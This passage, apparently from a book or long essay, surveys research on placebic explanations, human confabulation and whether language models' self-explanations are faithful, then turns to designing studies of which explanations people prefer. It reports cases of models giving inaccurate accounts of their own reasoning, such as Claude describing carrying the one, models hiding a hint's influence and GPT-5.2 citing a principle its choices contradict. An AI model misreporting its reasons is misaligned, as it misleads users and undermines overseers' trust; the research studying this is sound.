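"Because the algorithm calculated it" is an appeal to authority that looks like an explanation but contains almost no information. Psychologists call such reasons "placebic". The term comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter approached 120 people about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The table shows how many people agreed.

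| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason made no difference to large favours, so the table doesn't support the conclusion in popular books that any reason works as well as a good one. Even the result for small favours is uncertain, because each group had only 15 or 16 people. The statistician Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that the 33-point difference between no reason and the empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. With small and large favours combined, the difference shrinks to 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11.

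Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the experiment with different wording and did not reproduce the result. People at copying machines were less willing to help someone who didn't want to wait than someone who felt really sick, so they evidently listened to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of empty reasons in software. Thirty people used a mock-up nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw real ones that described the calculation and how certain the system was.

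| Explanations shown | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. One of the placebic explanations also had some content. Its reason, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", was worthless, but it came with a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and people in this group who chose the salad said that they wanted the best result for the mother.

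Larger experiments have measured what people learn from an explanation separately from how they feel about it. In a chess study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", with informative ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". People given informative explanations did better on later puzzles. For *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers asked 189 Americans to choose the best ages for imaginary people to claim their Social Security pensions. After practising with informative explanations, people's choices were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 after placebic explanations and 2.87 after none. Informative explanations clearly beat placebic ones, but their advantage over no explanation was statistically significant only for the bonuses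 people earned, not for their errors.

People were equally satisfied with the software whether its explanations were informative or placebic (containing no real information). But people given placebic explanations were no more satisfied with their practice than people given none, which contradicts the idea that people are always more satisfied with an explanation than without one.

Other studies have found that bad explanations can make people trust a system less, underestimate its accuracy or follow it less often. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust, and for a moderately accurate system, explanations that didn't match its workings lowered that trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated a system's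 accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of bad explanation. "The algorithm needs these details" gives people nothing to object to, whereas people can notice the mistake when an explanation points to the wrong part of a picture. Empty explanations are therefore harder for users to catch. A designer can catch many of them by asking whether the same words would fit the opposite decision. "This train best suits your needs" would fit the 8:00 as well as the 7:10, but an explanation that cites the delay record wouldn't.

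Language models may be susceptible to empty explanations too. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as stand-ins for people reading written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations didn't make the models more accurate on any of five tasks, but having text to read raised their confidence, whatever the text contained. When the forecasting program received abnormal data, the explanations seemed to make the models less likely to flag its forecasts as unreliable.

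## Checking whether a language model's stated reasons are true

A language model that books the consultant's train can answer her "why?" with a score, a goal, a habit or a company policy, and each answer will read well even if it had nothing to do with the booking. A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an output. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the output. Readers cannot judge faithfulness from the text alone, because how sensible an account sounds does not establish whether it is true. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) point out in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that there is also no known true explanation to compare it with. Researchers therefore test self-explanations indirectly, mostly by changing a model's input and observing its output.

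### People who cite the wrong reason

Psychologists had the same problem with people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

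In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. Those who had memorised "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such word pairs, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had named Tide, students said that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it, though nearly all could still recall the word pairs.

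Nisbett and Wilson don't think these people were lying. In their view, people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. Quality is a plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings and position isn't, so people cite quality. They cite the true cause when it is noticeable and plausible, but they would have cited it even if it had had no effect.

In an older experiment, the psychologist Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord moving, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had already found didn't help. All of them credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had played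 any role.

These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in daily life, since Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations where they would be. Other psychologists have defended people's access to at least some of their mental processes. But a language model learns from what people write, which includes many of their theories about why people do things.

### Carrying the one

Anthropic used circuit tracing to find a clear case of a false self-explanation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. The network ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating features for a sum near 92. The other computed only the last digit, with features for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activating features for a sum ending in 5.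 The two results combined to give 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But the circuit showed the two parallel calculations and no carrying.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own method of calculating. Nothing in its training required its explanations to match that method. The reply is false as an account of what the model did, but it still justifies the answer, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95.

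Some other self-explanations are more accurate. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it wrote down an intermediate step, the square root of 64, and features for that step were active. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps leading to the hinted number. The written working would have looked plausible to a reader in all three cases. Tracing is slow, so researchers also need faster tests.

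### Changing what the model cites

A tester can check a model's stated reasons in the same way as an agent's goals, by changing the circumstances. Suppose a model's stated reason for booking the 7:10 is that the 8:00 has a record of delays. If it still books the 7:10 when the 8:00 has no such record, the explanation is doubtful, though the company's travel policy might have been enough by itself to lead to the same booking. The tester should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

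A model can also propose the change. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One of their two tasks used film reviews and had three steps:

1. The model labels a review as positive or negative.
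2. It edits the review as little as possible so that its own label would flip.
3. It labels the edited review. If the label flips, the explanation counts as faithful.

Each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in successful flips. Larger models also more often edited the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label.

In one variant, Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and agreed more with the human annotators, but fewer of them flipped the label. Someone judging the explanations by eye would therefore have preferred this prompt, even though it made them less faithful.

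A flip is also limited evidence. Adding "I hated every minute" would turn most positive reviews negative without revealing what had made them positive. Success on film reviews also doesn't mean that a model can explain a loan decision. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that faithfulness varied greatly across models and datasets.

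### Planting an influence

Changing the cited factor can't reveal a factor that the model left out. A tester can look for omissions by planting an influence, as Maier did with the cord. For example, the tester can add "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question. If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful explanation has to mention it.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether its answer would change without the hint. They had chosen the questions so that the answer would change about half the time, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases.

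One can also add something that should make no difference. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a task that was impossible, without telling them so. They had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With every action, they had to rate their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool described as resetting their "processing state" and relieving strain, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

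After a model used the tool, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points. The drop ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. A neutral tool that only reported the system's status had smaller effects, and none for Claude. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the returned message neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an instruction to ignore such language and rate only the progress of the task.

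Part of the drop may be regression to the mean. The tool's description told models to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. But regression to the mean can't easily explain why ratings were also lower over whole sessions when the soothing tool was available.

Szeider allows that the ratings may not report any internal state, or may accurately report one that soothing words can change. Either way, they are a poor guide to how the task is going. The experiment tested reports about a state rather than reasons for a choice, so it doesn't show that a model would misreport why it booked a train.

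### Predicting answers to new questions

A good explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do next. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of the patient's age, we would expect a different diagnosis for a similar but much younger patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They wanted a test that would keep working as models improve, because tests that check whether a model leaves a planted hint out of its explanation only work if the model follows the hint.

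Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first model's original answer and guesses what it will say about the new case. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
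4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each guess was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they add 6 of the 20 percentage points available, a normalised gain of 30%. A gain of zero means the explanations don't help, and a negative gain means they mislead.

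Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. On average, every model's explanations improved the accuracy of predictions about its answers, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers varied. But a predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% for one given the model's explanations.

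The averages don't show that between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so the principle it cited can't have determined its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar. Across all models, the normalised gain was only 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes cases.

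Any sensible explanation might have helped the predictors, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
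| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than those from other models, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that others lack. But the other models' explanations achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so another model could have inferred most of what we learn from a self-explanation.

### Finding a shared cause

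An explanation can predict behaviour without coming from the process that produces the behaviour. If a shopper says she values quality, we may predict her next purchase correctly even if she is only repeating what shoppers usually say. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore distinguish faithfulness (the report matches the behaviour) from grounding (the process behind the behaviour also produces the report). They reserve "introspection" for reports that have both.

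To study the difference, researchers trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. For Gregor Samsa, it chose between washing machines described by five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight so that common sense wouldn't reveal a character's preferences. The training data showed which option was right but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights, which they had never trained it to do. They then compared Qwen3-32B at two points in its training.

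| Correlation between | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choices and the intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| The model's reports and its own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it was choosing. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose almost as well but never learned to report faithfully. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, however, showed no lag between learning to choose and learning to report.

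Atkinson and colleagues think that the location of the learned preferences matters. A network processes text in a series of layers, and the preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the faithful version than in the unfaithful one. Perhaps the parts of the network that put things into words can use only what earlier layers have computed. An experiment on a smaller, 40-layer model supports this. The model reported its preferences badly when training could change all its layers, but markedly better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

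To test for grounding, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. In every pair, both models chose well, but only one reported faithfully. The researchers measured how much each trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. Choosing and reporting both depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, while in the unfaithful models reporting depended most on layer 38 and choosing on layer 49.

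This test doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it might eventually help with claims that nobody can check against behaviour. So far it works only in a narrow setting. All the faithful models were built on the later version of Qwen3-32B, so the measure may partly reflect the extra training.

### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training doesn't make a model's explanations match its behaviour, developers can train for the match directly. Li and colleagues ran experiments on a model to find out what influenced it, then trained a copy to predict the results. In the hint task, the copy predicted whether removing the hint would change the original's answer, and what the new answer would be. In another task, it predicted the effect of replacing some of the original's internal activity with activity from a different prompt. The table shows how often the predictions about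 Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

| Predictor | Removing the hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training accounted for most of the difference, but the model also had an advantage in predicting itself. The same was true when models described what a piece of internal activity represented. A trained Llama-3.1-8B described its own activity better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did.

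The trained copy is explaining the original model, and training changes a model's behaviour, so the copy's explanations might be true of the original but not of the copy itself. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing that behaviour. The behaviour still changed a little. For example, the original model might have followed a hint and answered A, while the trained model answered B with or without the hint.

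When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model usually described the new behaviour. It did so 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgments about people's conduct in Reddit stories, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Guo and colleagues call this "introspective coupling". Without the penalty, behaviour changed more, and the explanations instead fitted the original model better.

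The researchers also found the coupling inside the network. When they replaced internal activity at different places, the changes that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. This is good evidence of a shared cause, so developers may not have to produce new explanations each time a model's behaviour shifts slightly.

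Such training covers only the kinds of questions for which someone has run the experiments. A model that can say whether a hint changed its answer may still wrongly claim that it adds numbers by carrying the one. Li and colleagues warn that people could rely too heavily on trained self-explanations, and they want more rigorous methods to confirm them when the stakes are high.

### How much to believe

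A sceptic can say that language models, like the people choosing stockings, make educated guesses about the reasons for their own behaviour. Claude described the arithmetic method that people learn at school rather than the one it used, Qwen3-8B rarely reported that hints had changed its answers, and outsiders' explanations were nearly as informative as a model's own.

On the more favourable reading, self-explanations carry information, some of which outsiders don't have. They improved predictions for all 18 models, and in some trained models the same internal activity drives both the behaviour and the model's report of it. These findings count against the general claim that a language model can't have any access to the process behind its answers.

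Much of the conflict comes from what the experiments asked about. Mayne and colleagues mostly used cases with a short list of named features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Someone guessing the cause would choose from the same list, so a plausible explanation had a good chance of being true. People rarely give a planted hint or a parallel estimate of a sum as their reason, so a model that imitates people will tend to leave these out. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people's reports are most reliable when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and this seems to be true of untrained models too.

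When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a badly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not, so we can't conclude that models mainly conceal embarrassing causes. Faithfulness rose with size among the small open models that Mayne and colleagues tested, but showed no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. A lender can't tell from a newer model's size or its results on medical cases whether its explanations are true, so the lender should test it on loan decisions.

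### Whether usefulness is enough

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should ask whether self-explanations help people make decisions and act, as well as whether the explanations are faithful. They doubt that existing tests of faithfulness suit language models, because the same prompt can produce different answers and trivial changes, such as a missing comma, can alter an answer. A model may also answer from general knowledge after the tester has removed the relevant words, and an artificially edited prompt may make the model behave unusually.

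Testing can still be useful despite these problems, if it is done carefully. Repeated runs show how much of the variation is chance. Mayne and colleagues did this for two models and avoided artificial prompts by taking their comparison cases from real data.

Whether a useful explanation also needs to be faithful depends on what the listener will do with it. Suppose a language model rejects a loan applicant because of his missed payments but tells him his income was too low. The explanation is clear and tells him what to do, but a better-paid job won't get him the loan, because the explanation misstates why the model rejected him.

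Suppose a doctor asks a model for arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the model points to a blood test she had overlooked. The test result is evidence about the patient, so she can look it up and decide what it means without knowing anything about the model. It doesn't matter whether the test influenced the model's own suggestion.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend the second use, treating a self-explanation as an argument to evaluate. They also concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is right for the applicant but too strict for the doctor, who can safely act on a good argument even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Their paper contains no experiment, but it cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong. People may therefore call an explanation useful merely because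 it convinced them, so a test of usefulness should measure whether their decisions improve.

### When a system can't know its own cause

People sometimes admit that they don't know how they reached an answer. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of someone who instantly recalls his mother's maiden name and, when asked how, can only say that it just came to him. A language model could answer a question about arithmetic in the same way: "I can't observe how I got 95, but you can check it by adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens." This keeps the useful part of Claude's reply without the false claim.

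For the train, what the assistant can truthfully say depends on what it has to go on.

| What the assistant has | What it can say |
|---|---|
| A log of the information it received | "I looked up the delay record before booking. I can't be sure how much it influenced me." |
| The results of a test | "I repeated the choice ten times without the delay record and picked the 8:00 in nine of them." |
| A measured success rate | "When I say what changed my answer on questions like this, I'm right about 80% of the time." |
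| None of these | "I don't know what led me to the 7:10. A good reason to take it is that the 8:00 is often late." |

The assistant shouldn't claim to have run a test when it hasn't, so the software around it has to run the test and pass on the results. The assistant also shouldn't attach a disclaimer such as "I may not know my own reasons" to every answer. That disclaimer would fit any booking, so the consultant would learn as little from it as from "the algorithm calculated it".

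If a chatbot only passes on another program's decision, its own workings didn't cause that decision. A lender's chatbot, for example, should report the factors that the scoring program recorded. If it can't get them, it should say so and refer the applicant to someone who can, because a made-up reason would probably sound as convincing as the real one.

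## Designing a study of which explanations people prefer

A decision often has several true explanations, and the maker of a booking assistant may want to know which of them travellers prefer. Asking travellers won't reveal which explanations are true, because people can find a made-up reason as convincing as the real one. Travellers' answers will also depend a good deal on how the researchers ask.

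### Collecting explanations or supplying them

In a production study, people explain a behaviour in their own words, and researchers sort the answers into types. This can reveal types the researchers hadn't thought of, but the explanations people give may not be the ones they want to hear. The consultant might tell a colleague that the assistant "thought the 8:00 would be late" but still prefer to get the delay figures from the assistant. In a rating study, people judge explanations that researchers supply. Researchers can ask about preferences directly this way, but only among the ones supplied.

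In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) asked ninety university students to rate possible causes of behaviour. The students looked at eight pictures of "Ellis" in a kitchen, each with a short description such as "Ellis mops the floor". Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how plausible each of seven kinds of cause was for the behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives some of the average ratings, with the person first and the robot second.

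| Kind of cause | Mops the floor | Makes a fantastic cake | Burns the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious goal | 5.7 / 6.0 | 6.4 / 5.8 | 1.4 / 2.3 |
| Uncontrollable event | 2.7 / 2.3 | 2.3 / 2.2 | 4.1 / 3.5 |
| Disposition | 3.7 / 3.4 | 4.3 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 2.5 |

The ratings for the person and the robot differed significantly in 12 comparisons, nine of which concerned goals or dispositions. (Eight behaviours and seven causes make 56 comparisons, though the paper reports 58.) Thellman and colleagues conclude that the students took a very similar intentional stance towards both. That may overstate the similarity, because differences smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations can't reach significance in groups this small. On the other hand, 56 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about three significant differences by chance.

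The students also rated category names, such as "a conscious goal", and never read an explanation such as "Ellis wanted to please the guests". The study therefore shows which kinds of cause people accept when someone suggests them, but not which ones they would think of on their own.

To find out which explanations people give spontaneously, researchers need a production study, in which participants explain behavior in their own words. De Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, collected people's free explanations of what robots and humans did and coded them by type. Thellman and de Graaf cite this study and another as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same folk psychology they use for humans, but only de Graaf and Malle's design can show that the explanations are spontaneous.

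Comparing how people explain human and robot behaviour works best with behaviours that people judge alike in both. If people think that a human broke a glass by accident and a robot broke one on purpose, they will explain the two events differently for that reason alone. De Graaf and Malle had already compared judgments of human and robot behaviours in a 2018 paper, which reported a robust set of behaviours that people judged alike and some that they judged differently.

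### Coding a sentence

To count types of explanation, researchers need rules for telling them apart. Malle (2000), in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, turns his four modes of explanation into three questions for the coder:

1. Does the explainer see the behaviour as intentional? If not, the explanation is a cause.
2. Does it explain why the agent formed the intention, or only how the agent managed to carry it out? If only how, it is an enabling factor.
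3. Did the agent have the cited content in mind when forming the intention? If so, it is a reason. If not, it is causal history.

Suppose someone writes, "The assistant booked the 7:10 because it thought the 8:00 would be late." The writer treats the booking as intentional, explains the intention and cites something the assistant supposedly had in mind, so the explanation is a reason. The coder can check this by rephrasing it as "It thought the 8:00 would be late, and that was its reason for choosing to book the 7:10," which is clumsy but makes sense.

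The coder then gives the reason three digits. The first is 3 if the reason is "marked", meaning the writer used a mental state verb such as "thought" or "wanted", and 4 if not. The second is 2 if the reason is about the situation and 4 if it is about another person. The third is 1 for a desire, 2 for a belief and 3 for a valuing. The sentence gets the code 322 because its reason is a marked belief about the situation.

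| Explanation of the booking | Code | Type |
|---|---|---|
| It thought the 8:00 would be late | 322 | Marked belief about the situation |
| The 8:00 would be late | 422 | Unmarked belief about the situation |
| It wanted her to be on time | 341 | Marked desire about another person |
| So that she would be on time | 441 | Unmarked desire about another person |
| It is cautious | 215 | Causal history, a trait of the agent |

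The same words can need different codes depending on the behaviour they explain. "Because its battery was low" gives a robot's reason if it drove to the charger, but only a cause if it stopped halfway across the room. At least two people should therefore code the sentences independently, so that the researchers can report how often the coders agreed.

Coding schemes also differ, so two studies could report different numbers of "belief explanations" for identical answers. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), a study of the explanations people expect robots to give, codes "The fridge was empty" as an unmarked perception. Under Malle's rules, it would be an unmarked belief if it explained an intentional action.

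The codes also don't show what people think a robot is. Thellman and colleagues point out that people watching a Donald Duck film understand that Donald is angry about his stolen pancakes without believing that he exists. In *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, Datteri (2024) distinguishes several attitudes a speaker could have when saying "the robot wants to recharge". The speaker may believe the robot has this desire, treat the desire as part of a story, or mean that something non-mental in the robot makes the sentence true. A researcher who wants to know which attitude participants hold has to ask them separately.

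### Mapping which explanations seem alike

Researchers can also ask people how explanations relate to one another. In *How can I explain this to you?*, Nettle describes doing this with Karthik Panchanathan and Willem Frankenhuis. They told British adults about a human behaviour, such as the large number of murders in a certain town, and presented one of 12 types of explanation as established. The participants then rated how similar each of the other 11 was to it.

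The explanations fell into three groups. Biological explanations, which cited hormones, genes and evolution, were clearly separate from the rest. The others split less sharply into psychological explanations, such as choice and motivation, and social ones, such as culture and social pressure. The number of groups depended somewhat on the settings of the statistical method.

Other participants rated how far two explanations could both be true. Their answers followed the similarity ratings almost perfectly, so people thought that dissimilar explanations excluded each other. Nettle considers this a mistake. Masses and velocities can correctly explain a fatal car accident, and so can the driver's negligence. People who read a biological explanation also inferred that the behaviour would be hard to change and that drugs were more likely to work.

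If people think about machines in the same way, a consultant who hears that the 7:10 got the highest score may conclude that the assistant wasn't trying to get her there on time. An answer that gives both the score and the goal might even seem contradictory to her. A rating study that makes people choose one type would then miss the problem, because it doesn't test whether they could accept both.

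All the study's explanations concerned human behaviour, so it isn't yet evidence about machines. Hormones and genes have no obvious counterpart in software. People also know that someone built the booking assistant for a purpose, which may make it easier for them to accept a mechanism and a goal together. To test this, researchers could repeat the study with explanations such as a score, a default setting, the training data, a belief and a company policy, and ask participants how similar and how compatible they find them.

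### Who writes the explanations

Researchers running a rating study can write the explanations themselves. This lets them match the explanations closely, but they may write the type they favour more skilfully. They can instead collect explanations from one group of people and have another group rate them. These will sound natural, but few people can write a good mechanistic explanation of software, so that type may get low ratings because there are few good examples of it.

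A language model can describe the same event in several styles. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, used this idea to build a research platform that simulates a small wheeled robot in a bookshop and a house. The software stores the robot's beliefs, desires and intentions, and a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 puts them into words. In one scene, the user sends the robot to the wellness shelf in the bookshop.

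| Style | Part of the robot's reply |
|---|---|
| Mentalistic | "I believe I know where I'm going" |
| Teleological | "The goal of this movement is to navigate to the wellness location" |
| Mechanistic | "Publishing Twist: linear.x=-1.56, linear.y=-1.59" |

Pisaneschi and colleagues plan to show people a video of the robot, either alone or with one of the three versions, to separate the effect of the words from that of the movement. They have published the platform and sample dialogues but no results from participants.

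A researcher would have to fix the sample explanations before using them in a study. The mechanistic reply is false, because a "Twist" message sets a robot's velocity, whereas −1.56 and −1.59 are the coordinates of the shelf. In the mentalistic reply, the robot is heading to the bed in the house and calls the bed a cosy spot where it can rest. People comparing these versions would be judging invented explanations. The platform logs the robot's beliefs, desires and actions, so a researcher could check each explanation against the log before showing it to anyone. The researcher would also have to add why-questions, because the user in the sample dialogues asks where the robot is and what state it is in, but never why it did something.

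### What to hold constant

If two explanations differ in several ways, researchers can't tell from a preference for one of them which difference mattered. The robot's behaviour should therefore be the same for every explanation. Pisaneschi and colleagues intend this, but their language model also chooses the robot's actions and takes the explanation style as an input, so the style could change the behaviour. It is safer to record the robot once and write all three explanations for that recording.

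The explanations should also express the same degree of certainty. The mentalistic robot says it is 95% confident of its position, whereas the mechanistic one gives only coordinates. People might prefer the mentalistic robot because it hedges, rather than because it describes its beliefs. In *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility*, Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues (2013) found that people accepted explanations more often from a partner who seemed uncertain.

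For the train, a closely matched set could look like this:

- The assistant booked the 7:10 because it believed that the 8:00 was often late.
- The assistant booked the 7:10 in order to avoid the 8:00, which is often late.
- The assistant booked the 7:10 because frequent delays had lowered the 8:00's score.

All three mention the delays and imply the same foil. But matching them this closely makes the study a test of wording. In practice, a mechanistic explanation might give the scores and a reason explanation might mention the meeting, and travellers may prefer one type because of what it tells them. Researchers should match the content if they want to know whether "believed" puts people off, but let it differ if they want to choose between two finished designs. In that case, they shouldn't attribute the result to the wording.

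The researcher also has to decide whether each person sees one version or all of them. Someone who sees all three can compare them directly but may guess what the study is about. Thellman and colleagues showed each student either the person or the robot, and revealed the other condition only afterwards.

### What to measure

"Prefer" can mean several things, and each needs its own measure.

| Measure | What the researcher could ask or observe | Why a good result may mislead |
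|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "How satisfied are you with this explanation?" | The explanation may contain no information |
| Usefulness | "How useful was it?" | People may call an explanation useful because it convinced them |
| Trust | "Would you let the assistant book your next trip?" | The assistant may not deserve the trust |
| Prediction | "Which train will it book next Thursday?" | People may have guessed right without the explanation |
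| Decision quality | Whether travellers change bad bookings and keep good ones | The result depends on what counts as a bad booking |

A study can combine questions with observed behaviour. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a human tries to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looks away. About 19% explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the human was deceiving it. In a later negotiation, these people were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot. The result links what people say about a robot's mind to how they treat it, but doesn't show that the first causes the second.

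### Putting a number on an explanation's value

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it improves decisions. The researcher first specifies what might be true, how likely each possibility is, what the person can do, and how good each action would be in each case. In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy, which is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing one is worth a fixed amount in between, such as 0.5.

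The following patient numbers are invented. Of every 100 patients, 40 have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else should do no biopsies, because one would be worth only 0.4 on average. But 40 of the 100 X-rays show a shadow, and 32 of those 40 patients have the disease, so a biopsy is worth 0.8 for a patient with a shadow. An AI system predicts each patient's risk. Doctors who see only the prediction and the X-ray overlook half the shadows, but they overlook a quarter when the system also highlights the suspicious area.

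| Who decides | Biopsies per 100 patients | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor with no information about the patient | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctors without the highlighting | 20 | 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.56 |
| Doctors with the highlighting | 30 | 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.59 |
| A doctor who makes the best use of every X-ray | 40 | 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.62 |

Three differences matter:

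value of the information = 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12

value still available = 0.62 − 0.56 = 0.06

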